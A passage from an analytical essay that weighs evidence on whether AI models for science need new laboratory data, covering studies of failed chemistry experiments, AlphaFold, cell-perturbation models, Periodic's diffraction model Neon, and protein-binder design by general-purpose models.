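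Martin Burke and Bartosz Grzybowski, who led the Suzuki study, then looked for better conditions by experiment. Their team used an algorithm and a robot together on difficult Suzuki couplings and found general conditions that doubled the yields, according to Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles*. The new experiments made progress on a problem that thousands of published examples had not solved.

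### What models learn from failures

The best-known attempt to train a model on failed experiments comes from Haverford College in Pennsylvania. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a mixture would form crystals of a hybrid material, part metal oxide and part organic molecule. They used nearly 4,000 experiments and had to transcribe the failed ones from unpublished notes, as Physics Today reported in *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016). The success rates that Ding cites, 89% for a model and 78% for human experts, come from this study.

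The result shows that a model trained on one laboratory's full records can beat experienced chemists at choosing similar reactions. It doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because that would require a second model trained without them. The test also used new organic ingredients that resembled those in the training data, according to ChemistryViews, although within that range a closer resemblance did not bring more success.

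A later Haverford study, *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019), looked at which experiments chemists choose to run. It counted the amines, a class of organic molecule, in 5,010 published crystal structures of this kind. Seventy of the 415 amines accounted for 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines work better, the team ran 548 experiments with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and quantities at random within sensible limits. Seventeen of the 27 popular amines gave a good crystal at least once, as did 21 of the 28 others, so the popular amines did not work better.

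The team then trained simple models on two sets of reactions that used the same 37 amines. One set held 467 reactions that students had chosen over the years, and the other held 370 of the random reactions. Both included failures. They tested the models on 110 new experiments with 11 amines that neither model had seen. The model trained on students' choices was right 69% of the time, and the model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Because 69 of the 110 experiments failed, always predicting failure would have scored 63%. The model trained on random reactions correctly predicted 85% of the successes, compared with 46% for the model trained on students' choices.

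This design isolates the choice of conditions much better than the 2016 study isolates failures, but the team also chose the conditions of the test experiments at random, which favours the model trained on random data. In a more balanced follow-up, the researchers carried out reactions that one model expected to work and the other didn't, ten per model for each amine and 100 in all. For two amines, both models had made such predictions, and the model trained on the students' data did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. For the other six amines, only the model trained on random experiments had made such predictions, and at least one of them worked for every amine, so it found reactions that the more cautious model trained on human choices had missed.

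Chemists at a small college produced the better training set, which was also a fifth smaller. This is a problem for an argument that relies on the volume of data, but it supports the founders' view that experiments designed for training are worth more than experiments people happened to run.

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 396,000 reactions from US patents to write out the product of a reaction as text. They then adapted it to reactions in which an atom such as bromine can attach at several places on a ring-shaped molecule. Further training on 220 correct examples raised its accuracy from about 55% to 68%, but the same training on only 22 correct examples brought no improvement. Reinforcement learning on those 22 examples plus 748 negative ones raised accuracy to 59%.

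The 748 negative examples added about 4 percentage points, while 198 more correct examples added almost 14. Some of the 4 points may come from the change of training method. The team generated the negative examples on a computer by moving the atom to a wrong position, rather than taking them from failed experiments. This requires no experiments, but it only works where chemists already know the correct position.

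Toniato and colleagues repeated the comparison with results from real screens of reaction conditions, counting reactions with a yield of 1% or less as negative. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 61.0% to 64.4% when successes were scarce, and it rose from 87.7% to 89.1% when all the successes were included.

All three studies found that a fuller record helps, but the benefit depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicts whether a mixture will crystallise needs examples of mixtures that don't, while one that predicts a reaction's product can learn most of what it needs from successful reactions. Each study tested its models on reactions similar to the training data, so none shows that failures from one branch of chemistry help in another. The studies also do not address Cubuk's complaint about noisy formation enthalpies, which concerns measured properties rather than recipes.

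### Whether better reporting would be enough

These findings don't prove the founders' conclusion, because chemists could publish more about the experiments they already run, without any company owning a laboratory. Experimentalists told Sun that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts. If that were true of all 80,806 syntheses that Lee and colleagues collected, chemists would have run about 0.8 to 2.4 million experiments to get them, and most of the results would still be in notebooks. Sun and David ask authors to describe sensible attempts that failed and to report conditions such as humidity and the type of container.

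Kearnes, Maser and colleagues (2021) set up the Open Reaction Database, a public repository that records organic reactions in a standard format, whether a person or a machine ran them. A team at Haverford College put its own database of reactions online and hoped that other laboratories would add their own failed experiments (Raber, *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions*). Structural biologists have kept a good public record of protein structures in the Protein Data Bank for decades.

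Companies publish such data too. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) released the data behind 66,000 screening reactions from the drug company Roche. *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* (Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) used screening data that others had made public to study how a Suzuki coupling works, and reports that chemists increasingly deposit such data.

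Progress has been slow, however. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a 2026 review, finds that reaction datasets still leave out failed attempts and details of mixing and purification. Another review, *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, says the necessary change in culture will take a long community effort. Chemists gain little from writing up a failed reaction, and even less from repeating a successful one under conditions that will probably work less well.

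Better reporting also can't restore details that nobody wrote down or supply results from experiments that nobody ran. The clearest example is the set of reactions that students ran at Haverford. The records included the failures, but almost all the reactions were at one level of acidity, so a model could learn little about other levels without new experiments.

Automated laboratories are well suited to that, because their instruments can log temperature and humidity whether or not anyone thinks they matter, and a robot will follow a random plan that a person would find tedious. The drug company Merck & Co used robots to run more than 3,000 carbon–nitrogen couplings on a tiny scale to map which ones fail. Christopher Welch, one of its chemists, said the lack of negative data had been "killing our attempts at modelling chemical reactivity", according to Chemistry World's *Thousands of nanoscale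 experiments create map of reactions that don’t work*. Sun and David expect robotic laboratories to produce more high-quality data within a few years than all the recipes published so far.

But this is an argument for automation and careful design, and a university or public institute can have both. A single laboratory's records also can't show the effects of conditions that never change there. If a company keeps its laboratory at the same humidity all year, its data will be consistent, but a model trained on them won't learn that a recipe fails at higher humidity.

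## Comparisons of models trained with and without added experimental data

Testing the weak version of the founders' argument requires training the same model with and without the extra data. The Haverford chemists came close to this because their models were small and cheap to retrain. A large model costs far more to train, and its developers have little reason to pay for a second copy that they expect to perform worse. Most evidence about large models therefore comes from comparisons in which something else changed along with the data.

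### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of distinct proteins with a measured shape at about 100,000, compared with billions of known amino-acid sequences. Even at six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. Scientists deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download.

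AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It first searches public databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together are a clue to which parts of the chain lie close to each other. A neural network then turns the aligned sequences into coordinates for the atoms. DeepMind trained the network on labelled examples from the Protein Data Bank, each pairing a sequence with its measured structure, and adjusted it to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured structures.

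The training structures all date from before May 2018. OpenFold, a public re-creation of AlphaFold, used 132,000 unique chains, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. *Structural biology* gives more than 170,000 structures, which probably counts the whole archive at a later date. If a chain averages 300 amino acids, 132,000 chains contain about 40 million amino acids. Lila's 10 trillion tokens are 250,000 times as many, although a token of reasoning text is hardly equivalent to the measured position of an amino acid.

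In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. The other teams could download the structures AlphaFold was trained on, so most of the difference must come from DeepMind's method and computing power.

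DeepMind still needed the measurements. Researchers had tried for decades to calculate protein shapes from physics, but simulating even medium-sized proteins required too much computing, and the physical models were not accurate enough. This supports Cubuk's remark about the limits of theory and simulation, at least for proteins in 2020.

DeepMind also improved AlphaFold with data that needed no new experiments. It used a first version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences that had no measured structure, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three predictions to every measured structure. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy, although the network was already highly accurate when trained on measured structures alone. The first network had derived its predictions entirely from the archive and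 the sequence databases, so the gain came from better use of existing information, as it does when small language models are trained on rephrased web pages.

Another DeepMind test shows that extra data can add much less when it overlaps with data a model already has. Jumper and colleagues reran the contest proteins with the same trained networks but fewer sequence databases to search. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 0.4 points without one large database, by 0.7 without another, and by 6.1 without both. Either database alone provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of both. For most proteins the change was very small, but a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold does much worse when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and gains little from more than 100.

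The same may be true of measured structures. OpenFold's developers retrained it on deliberately small and narrow sets, in some cases leaving out nearly all examples of a class of local structure, such as helices. It still generalised well to proteins unlike those in the set. But for some proteins, AlphaFold seems to depend on having the correct structure in its training data. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold has predicted the second shape correctly for a number of them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested a version of the network trained on fewer structures and attribute some of those successes to the training set. For shapes of this kind, more measurements may be the only dependable source of improvement.

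AlphaFold shows, as Fedus argues, what a large and consistent set of measurements can make possible. This point holds even though the data were public, because Fedus's complaint is that materials scientists have no such archive, public or private. But AlphaFold's use of public data does count against the idea that a developer must own the data. Trained on the public archive, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 on 90 protein segments from the next contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold, according to *OpenProteinSet*. The difference is well within the margin of error, though the OpenFold team used the original AlphaFold to predict some of the structures in its training set.

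AlphaFold is also a specialised program. Its need for labelled structures doesn't show that a general-purpose model needs them too, since a general-purpose model can run AlphaFold as a tool.

### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists have tried to repeat AlphaFold's success with living cells. Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but each kind of cell uses them to different degrees. Researchers can measure how active each gene is in a single cell by sequencing the cell's RNA. They can also switch a gene on or off and see how the activity of the others changes. A model that predicted these changes could replace many experiments, for instance in the search for genes that a drug should target.

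Several groups have built what they call foundation models to predict the effects of altering a cell's genes. They trained large networks on measurements from millions of cells, most of them from atlases of unaltered cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with rules simple enough to calculate by hand.

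Their first test used an experiment in which researchers had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of cancer cells. The team gave the models all 100 single-gene results and half of the pairs, and asked them to predict the other half. The rule they competed with adds up the separate effects:

predicted activity with A and B on = activity with A on + activity with B on − activity in untreated cells.

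The activities are logarithms, so if gene A doubles the activity of some third gene and gene B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold rise for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no results from pairs.

The models could still have been useful for predicting when the joint effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, which the additive rule can never do. Across 1,000 genes in each of the 124 pairs, the team found 5,035 responses that clearly differed from the sum, about 4% of the total. No model was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did, they were usually wrong. They may have had too few examples to learn from, because setting aside half of the pairs for the test left only about 2,500 such responses across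 62 pairs.

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was absent from the data used to adapt them. The simplest baseline predicted the same response for every gene, the average response to all the alterations in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat it. The team had asked the models' developers to check its code, so careless use of the models is unlikely to explain the result.

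### What helped the simple model

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then made a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of the data. They used a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y holds the measured activities, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each alteration. G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, and P does the same for each altered gene. W determines how the two lists combine, and b is the average activity of each measured gene. The lists in G and P can come from the training data or from somewhere else. The team could therefore bring in knowledge from different datasets while the model stayed almost the same.

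Lists of numbers that the foundation models had learned from atlases of millions of undisturbed cells improved the predictions only slightly compared with random numbers. Lists taken from a comparatively small set of experiments, in which researchers had altered genes in a different line of cells, improved the predictions more, and the linear model that used them was the only approach that consistently beat all the others.

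This is good evidence for part of the founders' argument. An atlas shows which genes tend to be active together, but two genes can be active together because one controls the other or because a third controls both. This is the same underdetermination problem, and adding more cells of the same kind doesn't solve it, whereas switching off one of the two genes distinguishes the explanations.

However, the transfer was limited. To describe an altered gene in this way, the team needed an experiment that had already altered the same gene in the other cell line. The predictions were also more accurate for genes that behave similarly in the two lines. So the result, which used only public data, shows that an experiment in one type of cell can partly replace the same experiment in another. It doesn't show that a model can learn from experiments on a thousand genes to predict the effect of altering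 an untested one, which would be closer to the transfer between fields that Lila hopes for.

Other groups have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia, all from the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (2025) that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models at predicting the effects of genetic changes. *Systema* tested three well-known methods on ten datasets covering five cell lines and found that simple averages did about as well. In the related task of predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a calibration method without a neural network did at least as well as deep-learning models.

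There is less evidence on drugs, partly because many of these models can't predict their effects. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that covers both genetic changes and chemicals, but none of the other models in its comparison could predict the effect of a chemical.

The question is also still open for genetic changes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. For example, a drug company looking for the ten genes with the largest effect may not care how well a model predicts the other 19,000.

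### Quantity, variety or quality

The weak results could be due to too little data, too little variety or poor measurements. The number of cells was probably not the main problem. Random error in an average over n cells is proportional to 1/√n, so measuring 100 times as many cells makes the estimated effect of an alteration ten times as precise, but it provides no information about a gene that nobody has altered. The atlases had millions of cells and helped little, which suggests that the variety of alterations matters more than the number of cells.

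Variety alone may not explain these results. If the average of all altered cells predicts the effect of each alteration well, much of the measured change must be common to all alterations. Cells may react to the procedure itself, for example. A model can then score well by learning the shared reaction, and noise may hide small differences between genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also kept experiments that may have failed, since the alteration had not changed the activity of its target gene. A larger dataset with the same faults would cost more without correcting them.

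Larger datasets such as Tahoe-100M and X-Atlas/Orion offer a way to separate these explanations. A developer could train one copy of a model on a tenth of the cells from every experiment and another on all the cells from a tenth of the experiments, keeping the number of cells the same. If the second copy did much worse on untested alterations, the limit would be the variety of experiments. Repeating some of the experiments would show how much two measurements of the same alteration disagree, which limits how closely any model can be expected to predict a single measurement.

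### How X-ray diffraction identifies a material

Periodic's model Neon, which the company presented in September 2026, provides the most direct evidence about the founders' plans. It is mainly used at the end of an experiment to work out what the furnace has produced. A sample often contains leftover ingredients and by-products along with the intended material, according to DeepTech深科技's Chinese report on the launch, *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026). Chemists call each distinct crystalline substance in the sample a phase, and usually identify the phases by X-ray diffraction.

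The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers. When X-rays strike the crystal at an angle θ to the layers, some reflect from the first layer and some from the ones below. Rays from neighbouring layers travel distances that differ by 2d sin θ, where d is the spacing between the layers. If this difference is a whole number of wavelengths, the reflected waves reinforce each other and the detector records a bright peak. This is Bragg's law:

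nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. Each crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a series of peaks that works like a fingerprint.

The chemist Danna Freedman told MIT News that the tiny crystals in a powder keep the same lattice as a large crystal but in "a fully randomized orientation". This randomness removes the three-dimensional arrangement of the reflections, leaving a single curve of brightness against angle. Researchers have recorded powder patterns for thousands of materials whose structures nobody has yet solved.

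Mixtures are harder still, because the peaks of all the phases appear on one curve. With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, layers 3.00 ångströms apart produce a peak at 29.7° on the usual 2θ scale, and layers 3.02 ångströms apart produce one at 29.5°. If each peak is a few tenths of a degree wide, the two merge. A weak phase may show only one or two peaks that a stronger phase doesn't cover, and replacing some atoms with those of another element can slightly shift a whole series of peaks.

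The number of possible answers also grows quickly with the number of phases. If the ingredients could form 100 different phases and the sample contains five, there are about 75 million combinations. Chemists narrow these down using the experiment's temperature and ingredients, databases of known crystals, calculations of which compounds are stable, and published papers. Periodic says that a complicated sample can take an expert hours to analyze.

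Reading diffraction patterns matters to Periodic because interpretation was its early bottleneck. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides for a conference workshop, Agarwal (2026), who works on reinforcement learning at Periodic, named "intelligence" and high-throughput autonomous laboratories as two bottlenecks for discovery in the physical sciences. When diffraction patterns have to be read, a lack of intelligence holds up the laboratory.

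### How Periodic trained Neon

Periodic started from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese general-purpose model with a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* describes it as a model for long coding tasks, software design and work by groups of agents, with no indication of any particular skill with crystals.

Periodic then added mid-training on scientific papers, code and records from its own laboratory, and found that reinforcement learning worked better after it. The mid-training collection doubles in size every month, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a second Chinese report, which draws on Periodic's post *Nature Is Our Learning Environment*. The collection includes papers and code, so its growth does not measure how fast the laboratory produces data.

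The final stage was reinforcement learning on the laboratory's data. An attempt at a scientific problem can last more than an hour because the model repeatedly writes code, searches databases and runs specialised programs. Periodic also built a harness, the software that gives the model the conditions of the experiment, databases of materials, and programs for analysing diffraction patterns.

A diffraction instrument produces a curve, and someone has to work out which phases in the sample it indicates before it can serve as a training example or a verifiable reward. By contrast, a machine that pulls an alloy apart measures its strength directly. Periodic's data therefore consists partly of the judgements of the people who analysed the curves, and a model trained to agree with them may also learn their mistakes.

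The last stage of training used at most about 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips. 网易 contrasts this with the more than 100,000 newer chips behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison leaves out the computing already used to build Kimi K2.6, the model Periodic improved. Still, it shows that adding a speciality to a good open model takes far less computing than building a leading general-purpose one.

### Neon's results on FrontierXRD

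Periodic tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a set of 134 real samples that it selected because even experts find them difficult. The complicated samples with an accepted answer contained about five phases on average. All the models in the comparison used Periodic's tools.

| Model | Trained on Periodic's laboratory data | Success rate | Cost per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | No | 2.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | About 40% | About $7 |
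| GPT-6 Astra | No | Below Neon's | Just over $7 |
| Neon | Yes | 55.3% | Just over $4 |

At these prices, each correctly analysed sample costs roughly $8 with Neon and $18 with Fable 5.1. For a laboratory that runs day and night, this saving could matter as much as the higher success rate. Part of the saving may only reflect a difference in pricing, if Periodic counted its own computing at cost but paid other companies their normal rates.

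The scoring may make the rise from 2.7% to 55.3% look larger than the underlying change in skill. Suppose a model succeeds only if it identifies all five phases in a sample, and that it gets each one right with the same probability q, independently of the others, so that its success rate is q⁵. Then q is 49% for Kimi K2.6, which had a success rate of 2.7%, 83% for Fable 5.1, which had 40%, and 89% for Neon, which had 55.3%. On these assumptions, Kimi K2.6 would already have identified about half of the phases, and Neon's advantage over Fable 5.1 would be about six percentage points per phase. The practical gain could still be large, because a chemist who can't trust the whole answer has to check the sample again.

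With only 134 samples, chance also matters. The standard error of Neon's score is about

√(0.553 × 0.447 / 134) = 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range from 47% to 64%. If the errors of two models were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 6 points. Neon's lead of 15 points over Fable 5.1 is two and a half times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A lead of less than about 12 points would be less convincing, though a smaller one could be enough if the models tend to fail on the same samples. The size of Neon's lead over GPT-6 Astra therefore matters, and neither Chinese report states it.

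Periodic also prepared 198 samples from chemical systems (combinations of elements) that it had kept out of the training data. Neon again did better than the other models, so it had not simply memorised the answers for familiar materials. Periodic concedes that these samples are easier than those in FrontierXRD, which makes the result weaker evidence about hard cases. The samples also came from the company's own experiments. A model can learn the peak widths and background of particular instruments, or the impurities that a particular furnace tends to leave, and this would help it with new elements in the same laboratory but not in a different one.

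### How much of the gain the data can explain

Periodic changed several things at once in turning Kimi K2.6 into Neon. It added laboratory data, but also papers and code, which are mostly public. It used a great deal of reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's persistence and use of tools even when the examples contain little new knowledge. Neon could also practise with specialised programs during training, whereas Kimi K2.6 had to use unfamiliar ones in the test. The increase of almost 53 points is the combined effect of these changes, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

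Without any of Periodic's data, Fable 5.1 scored about 37 points more than Kimi K2.6 with the same tools, which is 71% of the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Neon. A stronger general-purpose model can therefore achieve most of the improvement that Periodic got by specialising a weaker one. Fable 5.1's developers may have trained it on public crystallography data, but they did not need Periodic's laboratory.

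The tools also made a large difference. Periodic's harness had 3.8 times the success rate of a setup that used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and standard diffraction programs, at about the same cost per sample. If that ratio applied to a model that scores 40% with the harness, the model would score about 10.5% without it. That loss of almost 30 points would be twice Neon's lead over Fable 5.1. Some of the harness's benefit comes from good record-keeping, which lets the model see which ingredients went into the furnace and how hot it was. Experimental data can therefore help a model that has never trained on them if they are available while it works.

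The fairest estimate of what Periodic's training added is its model's lead over the best general-purpose model with the same tools. That lead is at most 15 points, because the best such model scores at least as high as Fable 5.1. It still includes the effects of the papers, the code and the reinforcement learning. But Periodic started from a much weaker model. The same training might have lifted Fable 5.1 well above 55%, in which case the 15 points understate its value, or it might have added little to a model that could already do most of the work.

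These results support the weak version of the founders' argument more than the strong one. Training that included new laboratory data very probably produced a model that reads diffraction patterns better and more cheaply. But general-purpose models could already read many of the patterns, and identifying what an experiment has made is only one step towards a discovery. DeepTech深科技 reports that Periodic is extending Neon's work to planning syntheses and choosing the next experiment, where the company's data might matter more.

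To isolate the effect of the data, Periodic could train several copies of Kimi K2.6 with the same papers, code, tools, computing budget and reinforcement learning method. One copy would learn from the laboratory's diffraction patterns and another from an equal number of simulated ones. The simulated patterns can be made by calculating the patterns of known crystals, adding several together and including some noise, so the crystals in each mixture are known with certainty. If the two copies performed equally well on real samples, the laboratory data would have added nothing that public structures and physics could not provide. If the copy trained on real patterns did better, the difference would measure the value of what simulations tend to miss, such as unexpected by-products and badly formed crystals.

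Training more copies of the model on a tenth and a third of the laboratory patterns would show whether the amount of data matters. If accuracy levelled off after the first tenth, the founders' argument for large quantities of data would fail for this task, even if real data were essential.

The test should use more samples, including some from laboratories other than Periodic's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, each copy of the model would have to analyse about 1,500 samples if the copies' errors were independent, and perhaps several hundred if all the copies analysed the same ones. At just over $4 a sample, running a copy on 1,500 samples would cost about $6,000. Getting experts to agree on the right answers would be more expensive. At two hours per sample, 1,500 samples would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work.

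## Tests of general models and simulations that use no private laboratory data

Some of AI's most striking results in 2026 came in fields that need no laboratory. In February, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) described a Google reasoning model that was solving research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science under expert direction. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collected further case studies, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed in October. Two mathematicians quoted in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) say that papers in their field seldom explain why the obvious strategy fails, and published chemistry has much the same gap. A model can make up for this by trying the obvious strategy and letting a checker reject it. A proof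 assistant, a program that checks proofs, responds within seconds, whereas an attempt to make a material can take months and yield a result that someone still has to interpret, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The mathematical results therefore show that models can go well beyond the text they learned from when checking is quick, but not how far they can get when every check requires a laboratory experiment.

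The strong version of the founders' argument depends on whether a model needs many new measurements to come up with an idea, not just a few to test it.

### Proteins designed by general-purpose models

In November 2026, OpenAI tested a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, on protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the model designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one and might, for example, block a receptor. The model started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and used only reasoning and ordinary code to work out shapes that might fit them. For one target, the receptor IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialised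 models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

Of the 322 designs, 35 bound their targets, a hit rate of 10.9%. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between 7.5% and 14%. Results varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were against IL-17A and only one was against TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, the hit rate was 28% for IL-17A and less than 2% for TrkA.

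凤凰网 compares the result with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program that generates protein shapes. The two figures come from separate studies, so differences in the targets or the binding test may explain some of the gap. It would have been more useful to run the same sequence models and filters on shapes from a much simpler method. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 35 successes depended on GPT-6.2's ideas and how many on the specialised models' ability to make mediocre ideas work.

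In a second experiment, the models redesigned sequences for proteins that already bound their targets. They generated 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of them (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. The higher rates are unsurprising, since the hard part is finding a protein that binds, and the models started with ones that did.

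OpenAI also ran computational tests, and an unreleased internal model did best. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can design a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks and that the models are weak at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. It also describes binding as an early step and says that specificity, stability, biological activity and safety still need to be tested.

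The study relied on experimental data. The target structures came from measurements, and specialised protein models are trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive used to train AlphaFold. GPT-6.2 was presumably also trained on a great deal of published biology. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's written reasoning and code suggest it draws on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology together.

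A general-purpose model can leave specialised work to other programs. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic gave two of its Claude models a 16,000-word guide to designing binders, an account for renting computers, and the names of 16 targets. The guide specified no binding site or sequence for any target. Claude researched each target, chose where a binder should attach, installed open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One of them, Adaptyv, confirms that it did not know which Claude model had designed which protein.

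One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs against the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and all but one of those targets had at least one success. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound. A campaign against a single target took 24 hours and had a computing budget of $10,000.

For the protein RBX1, there is a comparison with other designers. In an open competition, 9 of 245 designs had bound it (4%), while 28 of Claude's 90 did (31%). The best of Claude's binders had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 for the competition's winner, measured on the same plate. The dissociation constant K is the concentration of target at which half of the binder molecules are occupied, and at any concentration c

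share occupied = c / (c + K).

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's binder would be 72% occupied and the winning binder 18%. But Claude had the advantage of designing its binder after the winner. Its reading list included reports from Adaptyv's earlier competitions, and Anthropic took the targets from Adaptyv's competitions and other public tests.

Anthropic also used public data to choose a formula for ranking designs. The data was a published collection of 3,532 binder designs that other groups had already tested, of which 391 worked. It has about eight failures for every success, and the founders say scientists rarely publish such records. The formula separated binders from non-binders better than AlphaFold3 did, with an average precision of 0.65 compared with 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

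If a new protein that binds its target counts as a discovery, these two studies refute the strong version of the founders' argument in protein design. Both used new measurements to test the designs, not to train the models. The founders could reply that designing a binder is engineering and adds little to scientific knowledge. They could also reply that proteins are an exception because biologists have spent decades building an archive of protein structures. The second reply is stronger, and Fedus has in effect already made it by contrasting protein structures with the poor records in materials science.

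### Recipes for growing thin materials

Materials science is therefore a harder test for a model that has only public knowledge. Chemical vapour deposition is a common way to grow films a few atoms thick. *Two-dimensional ASEP model to study density profiles in CVD growth* (2024) describes how researchers use it to grow molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor. They heat powders of sulphur and molybdenum oxide to about 850 °C in a quartz tube and pass a gas such as argon over them. The vapours react and settle on a nearby silicon wafer.

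Published recipes for such films can be very detailed. *Synthesis and optical properties of large-scale single-crystalline two-dimensional semiconductor WS2 monolayer* (2013) describes growing tungsten disulfide from 1 mg of tungsten oxide and 100 mg of sulphur. It gives two heating rates, a five-minute hold at 750 °C, the flow of argon and the position of the wafers, one face-down 2 to 3 mm above the other. A model given this recipe doesn't have to invent one, but it still has to adapt it to a particular furnace, because the tube's width and the position of the powders affect how much vapour reaches the wafer.

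Google tested its Co-Scientist, a system that uses Gemini to generate and refine hypotheses, on a semi-automated reactor of this type. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), the system designed a route from safe starting chemicals to MXenes, which are layered compounds of metals with carbon or nitrogen. The reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to the intended one. A general-purpose model gave useful instructions for physical equipment without first training on thousands of that reactor's runs. But the material's similar structure does not confirm that it was a MXene, and one promising product is little evidence of how often such recipes work.

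*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that language models proposing laboratory procedures generally recombine steps from instrument manuals or their training data, and do not yet invent new kinds of experiment. That seems right, but much useful materials research also adapts known procedures. The limitation would matter more for a problem that needs a new way of measuring something.

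OpenAI's LabWorkBench tests how well models understand the way changes to real biology protocols affect the results. It uses unpublished, proprietary data so that models cannot have seen the answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 55.8%, which is 88% of the 63.2% scored by GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. The 7.4-point gap fits the weak version of the founders' argument, though specialisation can involve better use of public papers as well as new data.

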